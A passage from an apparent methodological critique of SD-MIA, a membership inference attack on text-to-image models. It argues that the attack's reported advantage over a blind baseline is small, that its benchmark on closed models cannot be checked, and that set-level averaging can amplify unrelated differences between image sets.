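Qi and colleagues checked for bias by training a classifier to separate the two groups, and its accuracy was only 53.3%. Accuracy this low doesn't rule out the problem that Das and colleagues found, because their blind attack caught 8.9% of members at an FPR of 1% with a balanced accuracy of just 54%. If an attacker used that attack and then flagged further examples at random until the FPR reached 5%, the TPR would be about 12.6%. SD-MIA's TPR on the three older versions was 13.7% to 16.7%, with a standard deviation of three to four points, so its advantage over a method that never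 queries the generator may be small.

For newer models, Qi and colleagues built a benchmark from pictures in LAION-2B, a public web collection, and Flickr photographs from 2025. They used it on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, where SD-MIA did better than an earlier black-box attack. However, OpenAI and Google have not published the training data for these models, so outsiders cannot check whether the supposed members were in it. The two sets of pictures also differ in source and date.

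SD-MIA looks much stronger when the attacker tests a whole set of pictures. Its AUC exceeded 0.95 for sets of 30, which is about what simple averaging would give. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, an AUC of 0.66 for single pictures would become about 0.99 for the average of 30. Testing sets could help an artist find out whether a developer used their portfolio, but averaging also amplifies any other consistent difference between the portfolio and the pictures it is compared with. The artist would need a comparison set of similar pictures, with similar captions and dates, that the developer could not have used.
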